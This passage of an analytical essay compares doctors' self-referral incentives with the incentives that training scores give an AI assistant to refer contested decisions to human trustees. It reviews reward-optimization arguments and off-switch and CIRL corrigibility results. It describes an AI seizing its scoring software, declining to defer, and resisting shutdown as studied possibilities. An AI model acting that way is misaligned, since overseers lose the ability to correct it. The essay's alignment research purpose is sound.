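Two checks make other explanations of the result less likely. Fundholders did not pay for emergency admissions, and the 2003 study found no comparable change in those. The gap also kept closing into the second year after the scheme ended. Part of the original gap might have been a bookkeeping effect, because fundholders had a reason to dispute hospital records that charged them for too many admissions but no reason to correct records that showed too few. That incentive ended with the scheme, however, so it does not readily explain why the gap was still closing in the second year.

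Even so, the effect is small compared with the jump in IMRT. Fundholders could not keep the surplus as personal income, and health authorities often covered their deficits, so a referral probably cost them personally much less than its full price. The model also predicts that practices sharing a budget with fewer others should refer less, since each bears more of the cost. The estimates for 2000/01 were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

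Fundholding may not be evidence of under-referral. Fundholders faced roughly the price the health service paid, so the scheme brought the doctor's cost of referring closer to the health service's. Practices outside the scheme had the distorted incentive, because referring was almost free to them while refusing could upset a patient. The 3.3% effect may therefore have been a correction of over-referral. The study establishes that the threshold for referring moves when the doctor's private cost of referring changes, but not that it ends up in the wrong place.

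The way the health service set budgets also gave practices an incentive to refer more. A practice's budget depended on its admissions just before it joined the fundholding scheme, so each extra operation in that period meant more money later. Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001), in *Do doctors respond to financial incentives*, found that practices increased their use of hospitals before joining. Dusheiko and colleagues, who describe the study as covering 58 practices over four years, add that admissions then fell in the first year of fundholding. A fixed reluctance to refer, or a fixed belief about who needs surgery, would not explain why admissions from the same practices rose and then fell.

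How doctors are paid can have a similar effect even when they hold no budget for operations. Under fee-for-service, a doctor earns more by seeing a patient again and loses that income if a specialist takes over. Under capitation, the doctor receives a fixed sum for each registered patient, so referring a time-consuming patient saves work with little loss of income. In *The effect of capitation on GPs' referral decisions*, Iversen and Lurås (2000) studied a Norwegian trial that replaced a practice allowance with capitation and made fees a smaller part of doctors' income. Their model predicted that this change would increase referrals to specialists. Data from a sample of the participating doctors supported the prediction, though Iversen and Lurås call the study exploratory.

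A much larger comparison comes from Ontario, where specialist care requires a family doctor's referral. *What is the impact of primary care model type on specialist referral* (Liddy, Singh and colleagues, 2014) analysed two years of records for 6,370 doctors and about 10 million patients. Referral rates, adjusted for the characteristics of doctors and patients, followed the order that Liddy and colleagues had predicted. Doctors paid mainly by fee-for-service made 676 referrals per 1,000 patients a year. Those paid mainly by capitation made 694 if they worked in a team with other professionals such as pharmacists and social workers, and 719 if they worked in a traditional practice.

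Adjusting for differences between patients reversed the order of the groups. In the raw figures, fee-for-service doctors referred the most, at 827 per 1,000, compared with 814 and 755 in the other two groups, but their patients were sicker and more often lived in cities, both of which are associated with more referrals. If the records missed some other difference between the patients, the true effect of payment could be larger or smaller than the 6% gap between fee-for-service and traditional capitation practices. Doctors had also chosen how to be paid, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the doctors. In addition, 40% of the referrals were to diagnostic radiology, which often means the doctor orders a scan but keeps the case.

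Referral rates also differed by 3.5% between the two kinds of capitation practice, although both paid their doctors in much the same way. Liddy and colleagues suggest that a team can deal with problems a lone doctor would refer. A low referral rate can therefore reflect competence as easily as a conflict of interest. They also say that nobody knows which rate was more appropriate.

### What the records leave open about belief

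A urologist who sends more men for IMRT after buying a machine may recommend IMRT even when he believes surgery would suit a patient better. He may exaggerate its advantages to the patient. Or he may have come to believe sincerely that it is the best treatment for nearly everyone. These possibilities correspond to the three meanings of "underestimate" set out for the charity's assistant, and the Medicare claim looks the same in each. GAO concluded that financial incentives were probably a major factor in the referrals, but that doesn't establish what the doctors thought.

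The fundholding results slightly suggest deliberate adjustment. If belief alone explained why a practice raised its admissions before joining and cut them soon afterwards, the practice would have had to change its view of the same sorts of patient very quickly. A urologist who uses one machine for years has much more time to become convinced of its value. Distinguishing deliberate decisions from sincere belief requires measuring belief, which is possible in experiments on self-serving judgement but not from billing records.

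None of these researchers assigned machines or payment schemes at random, so each comparison assumes either that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel or that the adjustments accounted for the differences that mattered. The professionals had licences and reputations to protect, and most presumably cared about their patients, yet their conduct still shifted. An AI agent that responded only to its score would lack those restraints. However, the professionals knew they were working for money, which the AI agent would not be, so applying findings about doctors' fees to training scores requires a separate argument.

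### The Stark law and its exceptions

The Stark law, which governs medical self-referral in the US, prohibits doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain listed services to any entity with which they or their immediate family have a financial relationship. The government does not have to prove that the patient didn't need the service or that the doctor meant to profit. The law takes a whole category of decisions away from the person with a stake in them, and the charity's trustees could do the same by listing cases that the assistant must always refer.

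It also prohibits referrals that would have helped the patient, so the law has exceptions. The one for in-office ancillary services lets a practice provide some of the listed services itself. This is clearly convenient when a doctor needs an X-ray or a routine blood test to diagnose someone during a visit. But the exception also covered IMRT, which requires the patient to return about 45 times. Supporters defended it by arguing that doctors in one practice can coordinate care better.

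According to GAO, self-referring groups increased the number of IMRT sessions they provided for prostate cancer from about 80,000 a year in 2006 to 366,000 in 2010, and Medicare's annual spending on those sessions rose from $52 million to $190 million. Groups made up mainly of urologists and cancer specialists accounted for all of the growth. The number of self-referring groups also grew quickly. The exception covered new arrangements as well as existing ones, since a practice could qualify by buying a machine.

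Medicare could not easily detect this, because its claim forms did not show which services were self-referred. GAO had to infer self-referral by checking whether the provider who took the biopsy and the one who delivered the radiation billed under the same taxpayer number. It recommended adding a marker to the form and monitoring the effects. The Department of Health and Human Services refused, saying a marker would be complex to administer and would not address overuse.

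Patients often could not see the conflict of interest either. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required doctors who self-referred for certain kinds of advanced imaging to tell patients in writing that they could go elsewhere, and to give them a list of local alternatives. Doctors who self-referred for IMRT had no such duty, and GAO suggested that Congress consider creating one. ASTRO wanted Congress to close the exception, which would also have removed some of its members' competitors.

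The AIM Coalition (2014), which campaigned for a bill to narrow the exception, cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that doing so would save Medicare at least $3.4 billion over ten years. The estimate was for removing advanced imaging, pathology, radiotherapy and physical therapy from the exception while keeping X-rays and routine laboratory tests in it. The savings would come from needed as well as unneeded services, so the figure does not measure waste. The bill would also have ended in-house physical therapy arrangements that may have been doing little harm, since GAO's evidence on physical therapy was mixed.

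### Judges who rule on their own recusal

When a party asks a US federal judge to recuse, or withdraw from a case, the same judge usually rules on the request first. The judge's salary does not depend on the answer, but a judge who stays can influence the outcome, and stepping aside may look like an admission that the complaint was justified. The conflict is more direct than a doctor's because the judge is ruling on their own fitness to decide, although the stake is harder to measure.

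Federal law combines a fixed rule with a standard that requires judgement. Judges must withdraw if they know they have any financial interest in a party, even a single share. They must also withdraw whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, which requires them to assess how the situation looks to others.

In 2004, Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court declined to withdraw from a case involving Vice President Dick Cheney, with whom he had recently gone duck hunting. One of his reasons was that nobody can replace an absent Supreme Court justice, so the remaining eight might divide equally and leave the legal question undecided. That would be a real harm to the public, but the public had to rely on Scalia's own judgment of whether it outweighed the doubt about his impartiality.

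In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal* (2009), the US Supreme Court reviewed a judge's decision that he did not need to withdraw from a case. A West Virginia jury had awarded $50 million against the Massey coal company. While the company prepared its appeal, its chief executive spent about $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's successful campaign for a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin refused repeated requests to withdraw and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the award. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that he should have withdrawn. It asked whether the circumstances created too high a risk of bias, partly because it is difficult for anyone else to review a judge's private search of his own motives. It did not question Benjamin's sincerity or find that he was actually biased.

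In his dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts listed forty questions that this test left unanswered, beginning with how much money is too much. The rule about financial interests avoids most of those questions, but it would not have removed Benjamin from the case, because nobody claimed that he owned any part of Massey.

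## Whether an AI system has an interest that could conflict with referring

Urologists and family doctors earn money from their work, and a judge has a reputation to lose. The charity's assistant has no money or career. The half point it gets for a referral is a number that the developers' software calculates during training, and the assistant can't spend it. If nothing is at stake for the assistant, the argument from conflict of interest attributes to it a human failing that it cannot have.

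### The case that there is no interest

Kolt makes the legal version of this objection. Contracts and agency law steer human agents through their self-interest. Profit shares and performance pay reward them for serving the principal, and fines and liability deter them from doing otherwise. Kolt considers this self-interest "arguably absent" in AI agents, which would make performance pay ineffective. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that robots don't necessarily care about money but "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". Developers could program an AI agent to care about its own resources, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt also quotes, points out that this would artificially create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

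Kolt adds that when AI agents cause harm, the problem is often a lack of competence rather than a bad motive. A customer service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks skill, unlike a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense. If the charity's assistant pays the family because it never learned to notice a clash between need and waiting time, the trustees should want it trained better but have no reason to suspect bias. In principle, the developers could tell the two explanations apart by changing the score for a referral and retraining the assistant. If the assistant only lacked skill, its referral rate should stay about the same.

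The economic models are also harder to apply to AI than they look from their algebra. Their conclusions can depend on small details of the setting, such as whether an expert can choose what to learn. The models usually assume that the agent works for pay, that a court would enforce the contract, and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Economists have seldom modelled a principal who reasons less well than the agent, which is the case that most worries people who study advanced AI.

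This is a good reason not to borrow particular theorems, such as the one about fixed referral fees. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between the charity's threshold and the assistant's, which doesn't depend on a court or a wage. But that comparison does assume that the assistant's behaviour responds to its score, and it describes the assistant as weighing its own losses. An opponent can deny that the assistant does any such weighing.

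*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-developed argument for that denial. Turner imagines someone who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do so, such as recognising trash and reaching for it. The AI may later work out what the button does, but it has no particular reason to seize it, because training has strengthened its thoughts about trash rather than about the button.

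Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. If such an assistant had access to the scoring software, it would award itself a full point and leave the family without heating. Turner expects training to produce systems that care about something closer to the task, which for this assistant would mean paying grants.

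Turner argues that training can select for systems that earn high reward without producing systems that pursue reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals whose aim is reproductive success. He also points out that selecting for reward means selecting equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If a system earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours systems that pursue red objects as much as systems that pursue reward.

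He has since limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without building a model of its environment. He allows that intelligent systems may acquire weaker, secondary values about reward. He also says he had not analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. That is a significant gap, because language models have usually been trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Others reject the main claim. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, the writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. While this is unresolved, an argument that depends on the assistant wanting its half point would be weak.

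### How training can reduce referrals without a motive

The structural view doesn't require the assistant to want anything, because the assistant's "interest" is only the direction in which training pushes its behavior. On Turner's own account, reward makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. If the assistant scores better on average when it closes contested cases than when it refers them, training will make closing them more common.

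In this invented example, the assistant attempts ten versions of the Friday case during training. It pays one of the applicants in six and refers the other four to a trustee. A complaint about one of the six payments reaches the people who score the assistant, and they give it no points for that attempt.

| What the assistant did | Episodes | Score for each | Difference from the average of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
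| Paid, and no complaint reached the scorers | 5 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Paid, and a complaint reached the scorers | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Referred | 4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

A common training method compares several attempts at the same task. It makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to the difference. The five payments without a complaint push the assistant towards paying by 1.5 in total (5 × 0.3), and the one with a complaint pushes it back by 0.7, leaving a net push of 0.8 towards paying. The four referrals push it away from referring by the same amount (4 × 0.2). The calculation doesn't include what the assistant wants or how contested the case is.

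Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model that the AI company Reflection trained and released, gives a formula for how such a push accumulates:

d*L*/d*t* ≈ 2*κηg*π(1 − π)

π is the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and *L* is the logarithm of its odds, π/(1 − π). The gap *g* is the average score for that behaviour minus the average score for the alternatives, measured in standard deviations of the group's scores. The constant *κη* reflects how fast the training recipe changes the model. A behaviour becomes more common when *g* is positive and less common when it is negative.

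In the invented episodes, the probability of referring, π, is 0.4. Referrals average 0.5 and payments about 0.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so *g* is close to −1. If *κη* is 0.5 and one payment in six still draws a complaint, the share of cases referred falls from 40% to 34%, 30%, 26% and 22% over four rounds of training. The decline slows because training has fewer referrals to act on, but it doesn't reverse.

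The decline in referrals would reverse if the scorers heard about enough of the mistakes. If they received complaints about four of the six payments, paying would average 0.33 points, less than the half point for referring, and referrals would become more common. The half point therefore discourages referral only while fewer than half of the payments lose their score. Whether the resulting decline is under-referral depends on whether the assistant bears a larger share of the burden of referring than of the harm from being wrong, the condition derived earlier.

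Reflection tested this kind of forecast by estimating the learning constant from a single training run and using a companion formula to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the model's best score in several attempts. The formula above also predicted whether unwanted behaviours would spread or decline under different reward functions. Reflection used such predictions to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting and heavily templated answers. Few people would claim that a language model has an interest in formatting, yet the reward changed how often it appeared. This is a company's account of its own model, and it doesn't apply the formula to referrals, but it supports the claim that training can select for a behaviour even when the model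 has no motive for it.

The reply holds only if training included cases like the Friday grant, or if the tendency carries over from other cases. If the assistant trained only on weeks when the fund had enough for everyone, it might have learned not to bother trustees about anything, or it might have learned the narrower habit of paying eligible applicants whose documents are complete. Both habits would have earned the same score in training, just as pursuing reward and pursuing red objects do in Turner's example. They would lead to different behaviour when only one grant is left and two eligible applicants have complete documents.

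The assistant must also refer some cases during training, since reinforcement learning cannot strengthen or weaken behavior that never occurs. When Reflection wanted its model Beam to admit that it didn't know an answer, Beam declined to answer so rarely that Reflection first had to train it on examples of declining. Similarly, if training had almost eliminated the assistant's referrals, raising the score for a referral might not be enough to bring them back.

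The no-interests objection still has some force even if these assumptions hold. An assistant that merely tends to close cases has no reason to look for ways around a rule that makes it refer them, whereas one that wanted points might. But Kolt's contrast between motivation and competence becomes less sharp, because an assistant that earns points for closing cases may never learn to notice which ones are contested. Incentives can also affect the assistant even though it is indifferent to money. An employer can only offer a bonus and hope the employee responds, while developers use the score to change the assistant's behaviour directly.

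### Whether training makes asking costly

All this assumes that referring lowers the score, which is an empirical question. Beam's training is a useful example because Reflection pushed the model both toward referring and away from it.

Some of Beam's training tasks had it act as a customer service agent or personal assistant. A simulated user held back information that Beam had to ask for to finish the job. After this training, Beam also asked unnecessary follow-up questions and requested unnecessary clarification in other conversations. Reflection responded by adding two automated graders to the helpfulness part of the reward. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions. The other penalised withheld content, including unwarranted refusals and requests for clarification in place of an answer. Follow-up questions and requests for clarification both became less common.

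In the first part of this episode, Beam's habit of asking spread from tasks where it was useful to tasks where it wasn't, which is evidence that tendencies carry over. A habit of not asking could presumably spread in the same way. The second part is a clear example of developers deliberately penalizing questions. They had a good reason, because Beam was asking too many, and a penalty that falls only on needless questions doesn't conflict with anyone's interests.

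Penalising needless questions is difficult because the grader has to recognise them. Reflection based the weight of each penalty on the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that human labellers also considered faulty. A grader can have high precision and still penalise most of the questions worth asking, if those are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader flags 100 questions, of which 95 are needless and five are necessary. Its precision is 95%, but if the whole batch contained only those five necessary questions, it penalised every one of them. An assistant that meets a contested application once in several hundred routine ones would face a similar risk.

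The way Reflection scored conversations probably added to the penalty for referring. It cut each conversation down to the user's first message, and an automated judge compared Beam's reply with a fixed alternative answer. If Beam asked a clarifying question, the user couldn't respond, so the judge scored a reply that didn't yet answer the user, without the better reply that the question might have led to. Developers who score one reply at a time could therefore penalize an AI system for referring without intending to.

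Tests that mark each answer as right or wrong put similar pressure on a model that could admit it doesn't know. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model whose best guess has a chance *p* of being right can expect:

- Guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- Abstain: 0

Guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves that some guess always beats abstaining under such grading, assuming that a model has a finite number of possible responses and that the grader always accepts at least one of them. The responses' chances of being accepted then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a chance above zero. Even if there are a million possible responses and the best guess has only a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, it still beats abstaining, which is never accepted.

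*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely used tests that grade this way and give no credit for expressing uncertainty. They include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to favour versions that guess, even though the scores aren't training rewards. The same paper says that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and those ratings do affect the reward.

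Partial credit for abstaining can reverse this incentive. For one set of factual questions, Reflection gave Beam a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing still has an expected score of *p*, so Beam does better by abstaining whenever *p* is below 0.5. The training worked fairly well. Letting Beam reason for longer turned 41% of its abstentions on test questions into wrong answers before the training, and 12% after it.

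Beam received half credit for abstaining, and the charity's assistant receives half a point for referring, but these equal rewards have opposite effects. A judge compared each of Beam's answers with one that Reflection had verified by searching, so wrong answers ordinarily scored zero. The charity's assistant usually keeps its full point after a wrong decision because nobody discovers the mistake. Developers therefore can't tell whether half a point is enough without knowing how many mistakes their scoring detects.

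Even well-designed credit for abstaining may do little to encourage an AI system to refer contested questions. Reflection removed ambiguous questions with several valid answers from this part of Beam's training, which makes sense if the aim is to teach a model the limits of its knowledge. But the charity's assistant can be certain which applicant most trustees favour even when they are divided. If its developers' answer key for the Friday case recorded the majority view, paying the family would earn a full point and referring would earn only half, so an assistant certain of that view would never refer the case.

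### Systems trained to ask

Other researchers have rewarded models for asking, which shows that training doesn't have to penalize questions. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on about 25,000 synthetic conversations in which an agent helps someone with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as to book a hotel or a restaurant. One part of the reward was for the correct format, which included a marked clarifying question, and another was for the quality of the question as judged by a second language model, but no part was for completing the booking.

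In conversations with a simulated user, the model's success rate at completing bookings nevertheless rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. A well-chosen question saved more turns than it took. A reward for speed can therefore encourage questions if it measures the time to finish the whole task and the answer arrives quickly. Such a reward wouldn't encourage the charity's assistant to ask, because its trustee takes until Monday to answer.

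Reinforcement learning may not account for most of this improvement. Acikgoz and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of conversations, one where the agent asked and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. That method reached 45.7%, and its difference from the reinforcement learning result is well within the uncertainty. Training the model only to imitate the conversations reached 28.8%. The researchers caution that the training and test conversations came from the same part of a dataset, and that their reward has no explicit penalty for unnecessary questions, so in other settings a model could learn to ask too many, as Beam did.

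Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, used a reward tied more closely to what a question achieves. They took writing tasks from professionals in 25 fields and hid the recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document from the model. The model could ask a simulated user who knew both up to five questions. Each question scored 1 if answering it drew on the hidden information and 0 otherwise. A separate model, GPT-4o, then wrote the document, and a judge measured how many of the requirements it met.

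With questions from the untrained model, the documents met 50% of the requirements on average. This rose to 65% after reinforcement learning but fell to 46% when the researchers trained the model only to imitate example conversations. Reinforcement learning helped much more in social science, where the score rose from 65% to 83%, than in technology, where it rose from 48% to 53%. Under this reward, a useless question uses up one of the model's five chances but loses no points, so the model has little incentive not to ask.

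*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares training with patient simulated users and training with impatient ones, who may end the conversation early. In tests with patient users, the measure of how much useful information the questions recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2% for the model trained with patient users, and to 76.4% for the one trained with impatient users. Users also answered fewer questions after training in every comparison, though one of the four reductions was not statistically significant. Limiting a model's opportunities to ask during training therefore doesn't necessarily teach it to ask badly, and a model that asks fewer questions may be asking better ones.

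In all three projects, the model asks one user for missing facts or preferences that it needs to do the task well, so asking improves its results. Referring a contested question has no such built-in benefit. The assistant can pay the family on Friday whether or not a trustee replies, and a reply will improve its score only if the developers check whether the people entitled to decide would have accepted the payment. The developers could instead reward the referral itself, as Acikgoz and colleagues rewarded the question, but they would have to prevent the assistant from referring everything. Some willingness to ask might carry over from ordinary missing facts, as it did in Beam, but an assistant that has learned to ask for a missing bank statement may still not ask about a complete file.

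Whether an AI agent has a stake in not referring therefore depends on how its developers trained it, and can differ between parts of the same training, as it did in Beam's. Nobody could tell whether the charity assistant's interest favours referring or closing cases just from knowing that it is an AI system. The trustees would have to ask its developers how they scored justified referrals, how they scored closures in the same kinds of case, and how many of the wrong closures they caught.

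## Whether uncertainty about human values removes the conflict

Instead of rewarding the assistant with points for closed applications, the charity's developers could give it the aim of doing whatever the trustees want, while leaving it unsure what that is. The assistant then seems to have a reason to ask, because it can learn what the trustees want from their answers. Some alignment researchers have proved versions of this claim. Others have built examples in which an agent that is unsure of its values does better by not asking about them.

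These results all concern idealised agents that assign a probability to every possibility and usually choose the action with the highest expected value. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that nothing in the architecture of existing AI systems obviously corresponds to such a rule. The results therefore describe what an agent with a given aim would have reason to do, not whether training produces systems with that aim.

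### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action and a human who can switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Let *U* be the action's value to the human, with zero as the value of switching off. The human knows *U* and the robot doesn't, but the robot's only aim is the best possible outcome for the human.

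A rational human allows the action if *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the human's help, the robot has to make one choice to cover every possibility, so it gets either the plain average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger. The gain from waiting is the difference:

gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

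This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either above or below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

Suppose the assistant proposes to pay the family, and a trustee can approve the payment or block it, which leaves the money in the fund. The assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that the payment is worth +10 to the charity and a 10% chance that it is worth −20.

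- Pay at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Ask first: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The gain from asking is 2, so a referral cost of 3 would outweigh it and the assistant would pay without asking. The gain would fall to 1 if the assistant were 95% sure, and to 0.2 if it were 99% sure. An agent therefore has little reason to ask when it is confident, and none when it is certain.

The gain of 2 equals *qL* from the economic case, which is the chance of rejection (0.1) times the loss from acting wrongly (20). The robot in this game therefore uses the charity's threshold, because it bears the whole loss from a wrong decision and suffers no private loss from referring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point when they contrast their robot with the employees in economic models. They assume no inherent misalignment between robot and human, only the difficulty of writing down a reward that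 is right in every situation.

The shared aim therefore removes the conflict of interest, while uncertainty only gives an agent with that aim something to ask about. If referring a decision had a large enough downside for the assistant alone, the assistant could be unsure about human values and still do better by not referring it.

In the game, overconfidence can stop the assistant from asking when it should. Suppose the accurate chance that the payment is right is 90%, but the assistant puts it at 99%. It then estimates the gain from asking at 0.2 when the real gain is 2, so it won't ask if asking reduces the payoff by 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. But in their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from exaggerating that uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could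 choose from.

### Costly questions and unreliable answers

The basic game assumes that asking has no drawbacks. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drop that assumption and find that the best policy sometimes acts without asking. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game, and a "corrigible" agent lets people correct it or shut it down.) They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before each small task, such as picking up a mug. It would almost never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be nearly useless. They doubt that acting without asking should always count as a failure, since the robot in their model still values feedback and would stop if told to.

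Repeated decisions cause a separate problem. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human tells the robot to shut down in the first round, the robot has 99 more chances to find an action she would like, so it has a reason to stay on. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". Similarly, the charity's trustees would need to distinguish rejecting one payment from taking a whole class of cases away from the assistant.

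The gain also depends on the human's judgement. A trustee who approved nine proposals in ten without reading them would reduce the value of asking to 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, which is less than the 7 from paying at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot that regards being switched off as a random event, like lightning. Such a robot never does better by waiting, because the interruption gives it no information about *U*.

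Most people fall somewhere between lightning and perfect rationality. For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive

gain = *σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*r*

where *s* is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *r* is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The term |*μ*|*r* is what the robot would expect to lose if she overrode it at random. The other term offsets that loss if the robot is unsure and her decisions follow the action's real value. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler isn't able to judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

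Neth shows that even slight unreliability can defeat the guarantee. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because there is a 90% chance that she approves, and the average value is then 45. If her answer is the opposite of what she prefers with probability *ε*, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41*ε*, and Rob does better by booking without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%.

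The same calculation for the charity's payment shows how the value of asking depends on both confidence and unreliability. The last column gives the rate of mistaken answers at which asking stops being worthwhile.

| Chance that the payment is right | Value of paying at once | Value of asking | Gain | Error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
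| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

An assistant that is 99% sure would therefore stop asking a trustee who misjudged one case in 50, even if asking took no time or effort. This is reasonable if the 99% is accurate. But Neth observes that the off-switch game was appealing because designers who couldn't specify the right reward could rely on the agent to ask. Once answers can be wrong, designers have to give the agent the right initial beliefs instead, which is presumably just as hard.

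Neth also separates learning from deferring. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, Rob loses nothing by hearing what she thinks, as long as it can book the hotel whatever she says, but it has a reason not to give her the final say. An assistant could therefore be willing to consult the trustees and still have a reason not to refer the decision to them.

The value of learning depends on assumptions about the agent. An agent can prefer not to receive free evidence if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, because the evidence might mislead it, or if it isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks advanced systems should be uncertain about this, since exact updating is computationally intractable. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, notes that programmers can also make mistakes, and constructs cases in which errors in the agent's model of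 the reward remove its incentive to follow a shutdown command.

These objections show only that uncertain agents are not guaranteed to ask, not that they seldom do. Neth accepts that an agent might still defer most of the time, but argues that one failure could be disastrous if the action is irreversible, and that people often give misleading answers about their own preferences.

### When the human and the agent know different things

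In the original game the human knows everything relevant, but the charity's trustees don't, because only the assistant has read both files. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets each party see only part of the situation. It still assumes that the two share an aim, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty.

In their main example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

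| User's system | Value of running older code | Value of running newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, so the expected result is 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is newer. She refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected result rises to 1.75.

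Giving the human more information can reduce deference further. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. One type of code is worth +1, −2 and +3 on these versions respectively, and the other is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the pair's best policy is for the assistant to ask every time, which gives an expected result of 1. If she sees the full number, their best policy is for the assistant to run the first type without asking and ask only about the second, which raises the expected result to 4/3. With the full number, she can use the fact that the assistant asked to make a better decision, but only if it asks selectively.

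These examples involve no conflict of interest, because the user benefits each time the assistant doesn't ask. They do make a falling referral rate harder to interpret, since an assistant that refers less after its trustees become better informed may be serving them well. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the best policy in the game could still be worrying.

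They also identify cases where always asking is optimal, such as when the human already knows everything useful that the assistant knows, or when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. The charity could come close to the second case by having the assistant attach both files to the referral, provided the trustee reads them. If the assistant can pass on only part of the information, always asking is not guaranteed to be optimal, and letting it pass on slightly more can make it defer less.

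Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks the parts of the agent's objective instead of relying on uncertainty. There are five parts, including deference, truthfulness and task reward, and no amount of a lower-ranked part can outweigh a higher one. Nayebi claims to prove that such an agent is exactly corrigible in one round of the partially observable game. The charity would still have to decide what deference covered. An assistant that put deference first on every question would refer every application, and one that put it first only on contested questions would still have to judge which questions were contested.

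### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, argues that uncertainty about values can give an agent a reason not to ask. In his example, an agent is evenly split between the view that baking cakes is good and the view that killing people is good. It can make one cake or kill three people. Each cake scores 1 point if the first view is correct, and each death scores 1 point if the second is. The agent can ask its programmer which view is correct without losing any points, and it will adopt whatever answer it hears.

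If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the cake. If it asks, it has an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking one, or hearing "death" and causing three. The naive version of the agent values both results by the split view it holds now:

- Ask: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1
- Don't ask: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent therefore doesn't ask. It wrongly judges its future actions by its present values. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will know that cakes are good, so the cake should count as 1, not 0.5. *Cake, or death!*, an earlier blog post on the same puzzle, gives the corrected value of asking as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. This exceeds 1.5, so the corrected agent asks. Armstrong considers the mistake obvious in such a small example but easy for a designer to make without noticing.

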